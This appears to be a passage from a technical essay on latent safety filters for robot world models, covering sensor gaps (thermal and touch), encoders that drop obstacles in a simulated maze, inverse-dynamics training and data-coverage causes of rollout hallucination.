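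Kim and colleagues computed a latent safety filter, with its value function and backup policy, inside each of the two world models. They tested each filter with a simple controller that gripped the pan and held it still over the plate, so the wax would overheat unless the backup policy lifted the pan. The filter with thermal images lifted it in all 20 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 80 to 100 per cent). The colour-only filter lifted it in 3 trials and left it on the plate in the other 17.

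The colour-only filter took control from the controller, but its backup policy then kept the pan where it was, even though the only real choice was whether to move it up or down. A warning light would have been more useful, because a person who saw it would know what to do with the pan.

A simulated version of the task shows how a backup policy can learn to do nothing. A small vehicle drives around a flat area that contains a hot disc. The vehicle's heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises on the disc and falls twice as fast elsewhere. Heat above 0.8 counts as failure. Simulated thermal images show the heat directly. In the colour images, overheating becomes visible only after the vehicle has left the disc, just as toast with a burnt underside looks fine until somebody turns it over. The vehicle then still looks burnt after it has cooled.

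The world models learned from 4,000 random drives. When Kim and colleagues placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the disc, the filter with thermal images accelerated the vehicle off in time, but the colour-only filter left it there.

Staying has the highest value in the colour-only model. Suppose the failure classifier gives +1 for safe and −1 for failure, and that 3 in 10 vehicles that left the disc in training looked burnt afterwards. Hot and cool vehicles look identical on the disc, so the classifier rates both as safe and staying has a value of +1. Leaving has an average value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. A policy that maximises value therefore parks on the hot plate, and longer training in the same model would only make it better at staying there. Kim and colleagues say that such a policy avoids seeing failure instead of preventing it.

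### How much an image reveals about the danger

An engineer would want to detect an estimation gap before the robot burns anything. Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces the uncertainty about something else. For the safety label Y and an image X, it is

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anybody looks at the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(Y|X) exactly for camera images, so they train a probe that reads the output of the world model's frozen image encoder and gives a probability for each label. This leads to a lower bound:

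I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q)

The cross-entropy H(P,Q) is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Dividing the bound by H(Y) gives a normalised score, which is 0 if the probe gets nothing useful from the image and 1 if the image determines the label.

Suppose 15 per cent of the test images show overheated wax, so H(Y) is 0.61 bits. A probe that ignores the image and always predicts a 15 per cent chance of overheating has a cross-entropy of 0.61 bits and a score of 0. If it has to choose one label, it labels every image "safe" and is 85 per cent accurate. A score of 0.22 requires a cross-entropy of about 0.48 bits, and a score of 0.80 requires about 0.12 bits.

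| Task and images | Accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.870 | 0.221 |
| Wax, thermal | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.853 |
| Simulated vehicle, colour | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| Simulated vehicle, thermal | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Simulated vehicle, both | 0.981 | 0.903 |

On the wax task, the probe trained on colour images has an accuracy of 87 per cent, which an engineer might well accept, since it is only 10 points below that of the thermal images. But its balanced accuracy is 0.626, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its recall (the share of overheated images it recognised) and the share of safe images it rated as safe must add up to twice the balanced accuracy, or 1.252. If most test images were safe, the probe rated between 87 and 100 per cent of the safe images as safe, so its recall was between 25 and 38 per cent and it missed at least three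 in five of the overheated images.

The information score is only a lower bound on the true score. In the wax task, the program computed the label from the thermal image, so that image's true score is 1, but the estimate was 0.801. In the simulation, both images together scored slightly less than the thermal image alone, which is impossible for the true score because an extra image cannot remove information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that the bound is exact only if the probe's probabilities equal the true ones, so a weak probe lowers the score. The true score of the colour images may therefore be higher than 0.221, but to reach 1 it would have to exceed its estimate by about four times as much as the thermal images' true score does.

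The wax scores also rest on very little data. Kim and colleagues used 32 of their 40 further recordings to train the probe, 4 to adjust its confidence and only 4 to test it. Images from the same recording are very similar, so the third decimal place of the scores is not meaningful. The simulated scores, which come from 400 test drives, are much more reliable and show the same pattern.

Because the probe reads the encoder's output, a low score could also mean that the encoder dropped a clue that the image contained. Kim and colleagues later trained an encoder that received colour images and had to help reproduce the thermal ones, so training rewarded it for keeping signs of temperature. It scored 0.15, no better than the ordinary colour encoder. The information about the danger was therefore most likely lost at the camera.

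### Rice in an opaque bottle

The experiment on the prediction gap used a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle. The two world models were trained on 650 recordings. One of them received readings from a GelSight touch sensor as well as the colour images. The sensor films how a soft pad deforms when it presses against an object. A bottle full of rice puts a different load on the pad than an empty one, so the touch readings carry information about the contents that the colour images lack.

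The filter in this task uses a classifier rather than a value function. A learned controller proposes 16 actions, about one second of movement, and the world model predicts what will follow. The classifier then estimates the probability that rice has spilled at each predicted step. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the process repeats. Otherwise the arm holds still.

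Kim and colleagues had the controller tilt a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. It could represent a spill, and its classifier recognised rice on the table, but its rollouts usually ended with the rice still in the bottle.

Their general test for this fault compares rollouts with what really happened. The model receives a few recorded steps and predicts the rest of a 16-step sequence from the recorded actions alone. The classifier labels the predicted outcome as safe or unsafe, and they check that label against the real outcome. On rice, the colour-only model was right for 98.2 per cent of sequences and the model with touch for 98.5 per cent.

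The touch sensor makes little difference to those totals, because the two models gave different answers for fewer than one sequence in a hundred. In those cases, the colour-only model was wrong three times out of four: it missed a real spill in 39 per cent of them and raised a false alarm in 36 per cent. Most sequences are probably easy, with the bottle still upright or the rice already falling, and only a few begin just before a spill. Only those few show whether the model can foresee a spill, which is what the filter needs it to do.

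The simulated vehicle shows a further limit of the rollout test. Both models wrongly predicted a safe outcome in 1.2 per cent of the sequences, yet the filter built on one drove off the hot plate and the filter built on the other parked on it. The test uses recorded actions, which were random here, whereas a backup policy tends to choose actions whose danger the model underestimates, even if they are rare in the recordings. A good average over recorded actions is therefore weak evidence that a filter built on the model is safe.

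The two gaps are also more alike than their names suggest. The colour camera doesn't record whether the bottle contains rice, just as it doesn't record the temperature of the wax. Better latent dynamics would not correct the optimistic rollouts, even though these look like a dynamics fault, because the contents of a closed bottle cannot be worked out from its outside. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest point where something went wrong, and by that rule both are sensor failures. The distinction is still useful in practice. The colour-only rice model can recognise a spill once it has happened, so engineers can collect spills and use them to adjust the alarm, whereas the colour-only wax model often cannot recognise the failure at all.

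### Thermal images during training only

Giving the robot the missing sensor worked in both tasks, but it adds cost and maintenance to every robot. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues therefore tried using the thermal camera only during training. The world model received colour images as input, but its decoder had to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. Training penalised errors in the thermal reconstruction, which pushed the latent state to encode information that helps to estimate temperature. After training, the robot needed only the colour camera.

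The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, as did the filter with a thermal camera. In the rollout test, its F1 score was 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received thermal images. The filter improved even though the new encoder got no more information out of a single colour image than the old encoder did.

Two things could explain this result. The latent state also depends on earlier images and on the robot's actions, so it may have encoded how long the pan had been on the plate. Or the latent dynamics may have learned from the thermal images that lifting the pan cools the wax and leaving the pan on the plate heats it, which is enough to choose the right action without knowing the temperature. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effect on the latent states from the effect on the dynamics. Freezing one part and retraining the other would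 be a way to separate them.

The filter that had thermal images only in training intervened earlier than the filter with a thermal camera, and its timing was about three times as variable. On the brightness scale where 0.75 marks failure, it intervened at 0.522 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.208, compared with 0.695 and 0.073 for the filter with the camera. If the scale is linear and starts at 57°C, the lowest temperature that the camera recorded, these averages are about 67°C and 71°C, a loss of four degrees of useful heating. Lifting wax early does little harm, but food taken off the heat at such variable temperatures would cook inconsistently.

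Because the filter's interventions vary so widely, some may also come after the wax has passed 72°C, and those lifts would still count as successes in the table of results. The test therefore shows that the backup policy had learned what to do, but it shows much less about whether the filter could intervene at the right time.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used extra information in the same way in *PIGDreamer*. They trained two world models side by side in simulation, one on the agent's limited observations and one on the simulator's true state, and pulled the limited model's latent states towards states that also drew on the true one. After training, they ran only the limited model. They report a 136 per cent improvement in performance for 28 per cent more training time, along with better safety than earlier methods on two sets of simulated tasks.

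Huang and colleagues conclude from a theorem that an agent without the extra information tends to underestimate future risks. The wax and rice results agree with this conclusion, but the theorem supports it less well than the experiments support the method. The theorem shows that an agent that knows the true state can expect at least as much reward as one that must guess, because it can choose the best action for each state. The paper then applies the same formula to costs, including the maximum over actions. But a careful agent would choose the action with the lowest cost, which reverses the inequality, so the informed agent expects at most as much harm as the one that must guess.

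Extra information during training cannot help a robot avoid a danger that leaves no trace in its later observations. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes this limit for a wheeled robot that has to avoid a moving person. A teacher filter with full knowledge of the scene trains a student that receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. The student can copy the teacher only where the teacher's decision depends on something the images reveal, such as the position of a person in view. In the wax task, the time on the plate left a usable trace, but an unfamiliar plate setting or hotter starting wax would make that trace misleading.

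### A lower alarm threshold

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the same world model and changed the threshold by conformal calibration. They calibrated on the 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. Each spill's score was the highest spill probability the model had predicted for it, and the sixth-lowest score became the threshold. This was 24 per cent for the model with touch but only 2 per cent for the colour-only model, so the colour-only filter had to stop every movement with a predicted spill probability at or above that level.

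They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. An empty bottle cannot spill, so every refusal to pour it was unnecessary.

| World model | Threshold | Poured, full bottle | Poured, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 24% | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let 7 of the 50 full bottles spill, which is close to the target. The colour-only filter refused 82 per cent of the harmless pours, while the filter that also used touch refused 40 per cent.

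In the colour-only row, 14 and 18 per cent are statistically indistinguishable with 50 trials each. Permitting one pour in six at random, without using the camera, would have given much the same result. Calibration met the guarantee on missed spills, as it does for any classifier, but only by making the robot nearly useless for pouring. It did not help the robot tell dangerous pours from safe ones. Whether that counts as a remedy depends on the task, since most people would accept a robot that usually refuses to pour if the bottle held acid.

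Seo and Bajcsy tested a more selective form of caution, in which the filter guards against the worst outcome that is still plausible under the world model. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm tilts an orange block so that a green block slides off it onto a blue one. The physics was identical in every run, but small differences in the blocks' angles and positions, hard to see in camera images, led to different outcomes. With one learned controller, the arm failed in 56 per cent of runs without a filter, 39 per cent with an ordinary latent safety filter and 18 per cent with theirs. The success rate rose from 43 to 60 and then 81 per cent, so the added caution did not make the arm less useful in this task. When they removed the rule that excludes implausible outcomes, the arm stopped failing but also did not succeed in any run.

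Planning for the worst worked here because the images contained most of the relevant information, slightly blurred. It would probably help little with the opaque bottle, because a colour-only model trained on full and empty bottles should predict a plausible spill whenever the arm tilts one. The filter would then block nearly every pour, much as the calibrated filter did.

### What more footage could and could not add

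Rarity did not cause these failures. Kim and colleagues collected overheated wax and spilled rice on purpose, and roughly a quarter of the rice sequences in the rollout test ended in a spill. A thousand times as many colour recordings would not have closed the estimation gap, because hot and slightly less hot wax would still look alike. The simulated vehicle weakly illustrates this, since its world model had 22 times as many recordings as the wax model, but its colour images scored no better.

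More footage could help a model guess what the recordings don't show. With enough recordings, it might learn quite precisely how long a pan of wax takes to overheat on a particular plate. The model would then pass many tests but fail in a kitchen with a hotter plate than those in the recordings. An engineer who saw the failure might conclude that the model needed still more data, when a thermal camera in the laboratory would be the cheaper fix.

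The extra sensor may also help when overheating is rare in the training data. The failure label records only whether the wax is above or below 72°C, so a recording in which nothing goes wrong contains no example of the dangerous label. Thermal images from the same recording show the wax warming through 60, 65 and 70°C, which is a good deal of information about how overheating begins. A model trained on such recordings would have to extrapolate by a few degrees to predict overheating. Kim and colleagues did not train on recordings without failures, so nobody has shown that this works for the wax. Testing it would be a natural next step, and the recordings would be easy to collect.

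Calibration has no such shortcut, because even a miss rate of 12 per cent requires at least 8 real failures. Those can be collected with rice in an afternoon, but collecting them by burning people is unacceptable.

Both remedies also require someone to know beforehand which quantity matters. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which they could control exactly what the camera revealed, and they say that finding gaps in what the camera shows is harder in more complex surroundings. They knew that wax needs a thermal camera and that the contents of a bottle can be felt. A kitchen robot with both of their extra sensors would still have no signal for a gas leak.

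## An obstacle that is in the image but not in the latent state

The colour camera never recorded the temperature of the wax, so no encoder could have kept it. Mootz and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which every camera image shows the obstacle but the encoder may still leave it out of the latent state.

The experiment uses a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The maze has seven open squares, and at the start of each episode the simulator fills a random one with a block. The encoder receives two consecutive images of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the ball's position and velocity, which stand in for a robot's own motion sensors. The block is visible only in the images.

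An action consists of five pushes. If the latent safety filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is a hazard when its pushes, or the braking afterwards, bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8 per cent of these actions were hazards.

The test of whether a latent state contains the block uses 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair have the same ball position, velocity and proposed action. Only the block's square differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazardous action and accepts the safe one, which it cannot do without information about the block.

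### Situations that share a latent state

The fiber of a latent state is the set of situations that the encoder maps to that state. Suppose a certain push is safe in one situation in a fiber and hazardous in another. A filter that receives only the latent state and the action must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. A better classifier cannot fix this because its inputs would also be the same in both.

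Monitoring the world model's prediction errors, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, doesn't help either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show this with a system that has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The encoder keeps x₁, which changes only when the controller acts, and drops x₂, which grows by itself. Safety is

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂

and a negative h means failure. Let x₁ start at 0 and the controller do nothing. If x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1 for ever. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and doubles every second, it reaches 1.28 after seven seconds, and h is −0.28. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it perfectly.

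If x₂ shrank by itself or could do only limited damage, a filter could stay safe by keeping an extra distance from danger. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already worked out the margin needed to cover errors in the latent dynamics. A second margin, the fiber defect, is how far safety can fall between situations on the same fiber. Calculating it requires the true state of the system, which robot recordings seldom include.

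### Cells and overlap

The maze study replaces the fiber defect with the overlap, which anybody can compute from labelled recordings. Fibers cannot be counted directly because latent states are long lists of continuous numbers, and no two recorded moments have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states with a standard clustering method, usually into 100 groups, and sort the actions into nine bins by the direction and strength of the combined push. Each combination of a group and a bin is a cell. A transition is one recorded action together with the situation it started from, and the overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

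Suppose the recordings fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, and they hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5.

The overlap is also the lowest possible price of missing nothing, for a filter that gives one decision per cell. The proof is short. Let cell j hold aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1. In doing so it refuses all the safe transitions in those cells, which as a share of all safe transitions is

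(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

This share is the overlap, so no such filter can refuse less. A filter that refuses exactly those cells, which are B and C in the example, reaches this minimum.

One stray hazard can change the result. If the filter were allowed to miss one hazard in ten, it could accept cell B and would refuse only 20 per cent of the safe transitions instead of 50. The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With 96,000 training transitions in 900 cells, an average cell holds 107 transitions, and about 18 of them would be hazards if the latent state carried no information about safety. Almost every cell would then contain a hazard, and the overlap would be close to 1. With very many cells, each would hold a single transition and the overlap would be 0 for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data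 with the same number of cells, but a single value means little.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs, which differ in what the safety labels train:

- **Planner's latent state.** The world model learns without safety labels. A small classifier then learns to recognise hazards from its latent state of 192 numbers and the proposed action.
- **Joint training.** The same world model also has to predict the safety label while it learns, which should push its encoder to keep whatever the label depends on.
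- **Separate safety encoder.** A second encoder learns from the safety labels alone and produces 20 numbers, of which 16 come from the images and 4 are the ball's position and velocity. The world model and the planner stay as they were.

Safety filters have used separate encoders before. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built filters on general-purpose vision networks and compared freezing those networks with training them further.

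The maze study then gave all three designs the same kind of classifier and set each threshold by conformal calibration, with a target miss rate of 2 per cent. The calibration used one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes, so each threshold was the eleventh-lowest score.

| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 50 groups | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
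| Overlap, 100 groups | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Overlap, 200 groups | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The planner's latent state contained almost nothing about the block. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 1/80,000 as far apart as those of hazardous scenes from different pairs. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. After joint training, the latent state contained a little information about the block. The two scenes were about a hundredth as far apart as scenes from different pairs, and the classifier could use this difference in one pair out of ten. In the separate encoder, moving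 the block changed the latent state almost as much as switching to another pair did.

The share of safe actions refused is weaker evidence than the scene pairs of whether a representation includes the block. Mootz and colleagues also trained the classifier on the simulator's true state, including the block's position, and it refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions. This is only slightly better than the 30.2 per cent for the planner's latent state, which lacks the block, and worse than the 16.1 per cent for the safety encoder. A classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity refused 55.6 per cent. The classifier is small and does better when an encoder has already arranged its input conveniently, so the safety encoder's lead on this measure probably comes partly from that arrangement. The scene pairs don't have this problem, because the two scenes differ only in the block.

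### How a 2 per cent miss rate can hide 15 per cent

All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, as calibration requires, but the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards that only the block caused. The 2 per cent is an average over all hazards, most of which involve walls. The walls never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict those hazards.

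Suppose the block causes 100 of 1,000 hazards and the wall causes the other 900. If the filter accepts about 15 of the block hazards and 3 of the wall hazards, it misses about 18 in total, or 1.8 per cent, which meets the calibration target. In the experiment, the filter accepted 15.3 per cent of block hazards and 1.8 per cent of all hazards, so block hazards can have made up at most about 12 per cent of the total.

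A filter with no information about the block still refused about 85 per cent of block hazards, because it refused so many actions overall. In the scene pairs, it also refused the action in 81 per cent of the scenes where the action was safe. It treats certain combinations of position, speed and push as risky wherever the block is.

If one kind of hazard makes up less than 2 per cent of all hazards, a filter can accept every instance of it and still have a miss rate below 2 per cent. A household robot calibrated on thousands of spills and bumps and a handful of fires might never stop for a fire. Engineers could calibrate on each kind of hazard separately, but each kind would need its own 49 examples. A filter that cannot detect the hazard would also refuse far more, as the colour-only rice filter did.

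### What the filters did to the planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes with random starts, goals and block positions. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions. In 109 episodes the start and the goal lay on the same side of the block. In the other 41 the block lay between them, and a U-shaped maze has no other route.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
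|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The rates of reaching the goal and stopping short are out of the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the contact rates are out of all 150 episodes.

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a contact fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The other two filters had fewer contacts, 4 and 1 per cent, mainly because they stopped the ball so often. Whether the extra goals are worth the extra contacts depends on what the ball hits. For a robot among people, the filter with joint training might be better, although the ball reached only a third of its goals with it.

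The 2 per cent bound does not cover this test because it applies to hazards from the random actions in the recordings, whereas a planner proposes purposeful sequences of pushes. The bound also applies to only one hazardous proposal at a time, and a single episode can contain many.

The separate encoder also cannot help the planner find a better route. The planner still uses the original latent state, so its rollouts are practically the same wherever the block is and pass through it as if the square were open. The filter can only reject the resulting plan, so in a building with a second corridor, the robot might repeatedly stop in front of an obstacle without trying the other corridor.

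### What the training objective rewards

The planner's training objective is the more likely reason its encoder left out the block. Rarity doesn't explain the omission, because the block appeared in every image of every episode, and the separate encoder learned to recognise it from the same recordings.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves the result mentioned earlier, that an encoder can minimise the usual objective for latent-only models while dropping every unstable mode. That objective combines the prediction error with a regulariser that keeps the latent states spread out.

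Their proof works by construction, and a two-number version shows how. Suppose that a robot's state consists of s, which settles by itself, and g, which grows by itself, and that each action a pushes both:

sₜ₊₁ = 0.5 sₜ + aₜ

gₜ₊₁ = 1.2 gₜ + aₜ

An encoder that keeps only s can predict its next latent state without error, because the next s depends only on the current s and the action. If s has a bell-shaped distribution, the encoder can also rescale it to satisfy the regulariser, so adding g would not reduce the training loss. But without any further action, a small deviation of 0.1 in g grows to 3.8 after 20 steps, and a controller that receives only s cannot detect it.

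### Recovering the actions

Toso and colleagues propose inverse-dynamics training as a remedy. An extra network receives the latent states at the start and end of a short sequence and predicts which actions the robot took in between. Its errors also train the encoder.

In the example, suppose the robot starts with s and g at 0 and takes two actions, a₀ and a₁. Afterwards, s is 0.5a₀ + a₁ and g is 1.2a₀ + a₁. The network can't determine both actions from s alone, because that gives one equation with two unknowns. If the latent state also contains g, subtracting s from g gives 0.7a₀, from which the network can find a₀ and then a₁. The encoder can therefore lower its error by keeping g.

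Their theorem generalises this. For a linear system, if the recorded actions vary enough and the network recovers them exactly, the encoder keeps every direction of motion that the actions can produce within the length of the sequence. Exact recovery is an idealisation because the latent state may contain fewer numbers than the sequence of actions. In practice, they use the loss only to guide the encoder towards keeping these directions.

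This was tested on a simulated cart balancing a pole, using a simple feedback controller computed from the learned dynamics near the upright position. Over ten trials, the controller never kept the pole up when the model was trained with prediction and the regulariser, but succeeded every time when it was trained with prediction and inverse dynamics. On a simulated two-legged walker, the better of two models that used the regulariser reached an average speed of 0.46 metres per second, compared with 2.91 with inverse-dynamics training and 3.61 for a planner using the true simulator.

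In the cart experiment, models trained with the usual objective must still have kept enough information about the pole in their latent state to balance it. The models that had failed under the simple controller balanced the pole in all ten trials when paired with a planner that compared many action sequences and planned again after each step. However, they did not accurately describe the dynamics close to the upright position. Toso and colleagues used a single random seed, so the figures of 0 and 100 per cent are probably less certain than they look.

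### Why the remedy did not save the block

Mootz and colleagues had already trained the maze world model with next-state prediction and the same inverse-dynamics loss, but its latent state still left out the block.

The theorem guarantees that the latent state keeps whatever the actions can move. Pushes change the ball's position and velocity but never move the block, so the block's position usually doesn't help in working out which pushes the ball received. The encoder also gets the ball's position and velocity directly from the motion sensors, so it can do well on both parts of the loss while ignoring most of the image.

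Training rewards the encoder for keeping the block only when the ball hits it. When the ball hits the block and stops short, a model that has left out the block predicts the wrong position and cannot recover the pushes. If block hazards made up at most about 12 per cent of hazards, they were no more than about 2 per cent of all transitions, and in some of them the ball touched the block only while braking. This rarity may have weakened the training signal, though nobody has tested whether more collisions with the block would have been enough to make the encoder keep it.

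Other experiments also found that encoders favor what an agent controls. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a latent-only model with prediction and inverse dynamics on images of moving dots. When actions moved one dot and a second dot wandered randomly, the encoder tracked only the first. In another test, actions could move a triangle but not rotate it, and a decoder trained to draw the triangle from the latent state produced a blob averaged over all orientations. They acknowledge that the method may discard information that later tasks need, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for background clutter, but a driver doesn't control an oncoming car either, so the encoder could discard that too.

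Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, proved that training an encoder to recover actions is not always enough for control. They tested this in a video game where a paddle has to catch falling fruit. An encoder trained to recover the paddle's movements represented the fruit's position poorly, and an agent that learned to play from its output scored worse. They also give the example of a car at a traffic light. The car's actions don't change the light's colour, so the encoder may leave the colour out, and the car may drive on red.

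They also proved that a different objective does keep everything that matters for control, under idealised conditions:

H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

Here Z and A are the current latent state and action, Z′ is the next latent state, and H is again the entropy. The first term rewards latent states that vary, and the second corresponds roughly to prediction error, so the objective favors an encoder that includes every fact it can predict. The block stands still during an episode, so its position is perfectly predictable. With seven possible squares, encoding that position could add up to 2.8 bits to the first term without increasing the second. The maze objective has no term like the first. Its inverse-dynamics part prevents the latent state from collapsing to a constant, but it doesn't reward variety directly.

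The regulariser in the usual objective is a rough substitute for the first term, but any varied content can satisfy it. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes tasks in which the robot's pusher and the objects make up little of the changing picture. A model trained with prediction and this regulariser failed to plan in these tasks, and the paper's hypothesis is that the encoder had dropped both. It proposes adding inverse dynamics, which makes sense for things the robot moves. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts. An obstacle such as the block would belong in the uncontrollable part, provided something in training rewarded the model for representing it.

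### Labels that name the danger

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) describes a small test in which a patch in the corner of each image switched on and off at random. The agent could not change the patch, but the correct action depended on it. A probe on the latent states of four models trained without rewards identified the patch's state in 51 or 52 per cent of cases, about chance. When training also included predicting the reward, the probe was right every time. Labels on 2 per cent of the transitions were enough to raise its accuracy to 77 per cent. Safety labels can supply the reward that a model learns to predict. A model that had to reconstruct the image also kept the patch, along with everything irrelevant.

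Pendharkar's patch was unpredictable, so an encoder that kept it would have had a higher prediction error. When he made the patch more predictable, the ordinary latent-only model began to keep it. Unlike the patch, the block was always predictable, so its absence from the latent state in the maze needs the other explanation, that nothing in the objective rewarded keeping it.

Joint training separated only 10 per cent of the pairs in the maze, although by this reasoning it should have worked as well as it did for the patch. One likely reason is that the patch alone determined the reward, whereas most of the maze's safety labels can be predicted from the ball's position and velocity, so the block adds little. The label loss also competes with the other losses for influence over the encoder. The separate encoder was trained on the same labels without a competing task.

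The maze comparison cannot establish that this is the reason. The separate encoder was also a convolutional network instead of a transformer, and it was trained to predict the braking time as well as the label. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's model and the jointly trained model only once each, and the separate encoder three times. Training the separate encoder's network jointly with the world model, or the world model's encoder on the labels alone, would show which difference mattered. So would giving the label loss more weight, since they tried only one setting. Their results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, and they plan to repeat the comparison on other models and on hardware.

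A separate encoder also works only if someone has recorded and labelled the danger. The maze data could include many hazards, about 16,000 of the 96,000 training transitions, because a ball can hit a wall thousands of times without harm. Training on safety labels alone doesn't teach an encoder to represent an obstacle that never caused a labelled hazard. If the ball had never reached any of the blocks in the recordings, the safety encoder would probably have left them out too.

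## Hallucination and data coverage across 210 simulated tasks

The encoder in the maze dropped a block that appeared in every image, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped. Many false futures may have a simpler cause: the model has seen too little of the situation. Hansen and Wang (2026) trained models to test this explanation and released them as *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, along with a paper in which they argue that hallucination in world models is predictable and preventable. They define hallucination as a rollout that looks fluent but drifts away from what would really happen, and they regard it as mainly a problem of data coverage.

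### 427 hours of simulated tasks

Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. Robot arms push and lift things, stick figures walk, carts balance poles, and programs play small arcade games and 27 Atari games. Every frame comes with the action and the reward. The simulators are available, so anybody can run a sequence of actions and compare the true outcome with a model's prediction. Hansen and Wang trained on 200 tasks and held back ten, which they had developed for this dataset.

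The recordings are much more varied than ordinary data. MMBench2 has 65,600 runs and builds on an older benchmark that had 4,000 expert demonstrations. In some runs a program reversed, dropped or repeated the expert's actions, and in others it added noise, acted at random or did nothing. It often switched behaviour within a run, so an arm might wander off course and then recover. People played 1,400 runs with a keyboard.

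The world model has 350 million parameters and follows the published Dreamer 4 design. The encoder compresses each frame from 150,528 values to 4,096, and the latent dynamics generate each new latent state from random noise in eight steps.

### Bad pictures, ignored actions and runaway rollouts

Hansen and Wang separate three failures, and they have a measure for each.

In a perceptual failure, the encoder and decoder cannot represent the scene, so they distort even a real frame when they reconstruct it. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures this distortion in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth of the squared error.

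A model can also ignore the action. To detect this, the study measures the model's one-step prediction error with the correct actions and again with actions swapped between recordings. If the error is 0.020 with the correct actions and 0.021 with the swapped ones, the ratio is 1.05, and the actions hardly affect the model's predictions. The study counts any ratio below 1.1 as a failure.

Finally, a rollout can diverge, for example when the scene jumps to something implausible. Here they compare the model with a very simple forecaster that repeats the last real frame for ever:

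gain = 10 × log₁₀(error of the frozen picture / error of the model)

A gain of 3 decibels means the model has half the error of the frozen picture. At a gain of zero or below, the frozen picture is at least as accurate as the model, and the rollout counts as divergent.

Coverage explains particularly well why models ignore actions. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a dataset reveals about the effects of actions by the conditional mutual information I(A; S′ | S), the average number of bits that the next state S′ reveals about the action A when the current state S is known. Suppose a driver near a pedestrian can brake or drive on, and the two actions lead to different scenes. If the recordings contain both equally often, each moment carries 1 bit. If drivers brake 999 times in 1,000, each moment carries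 0.011 bits, however many such recordings there are. A model can predict such data almost perfectly without using the action.

They prove that knowing the action can't improve any model's predictions by more than this quantity. The limit applies when the test has the same mix of situations and actions as the dataset, so a model might still learn from other scenes about driving on. Bateman and colleagues accept that a model could extrapolate if its design helped it do so.

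### Warnings that need no label

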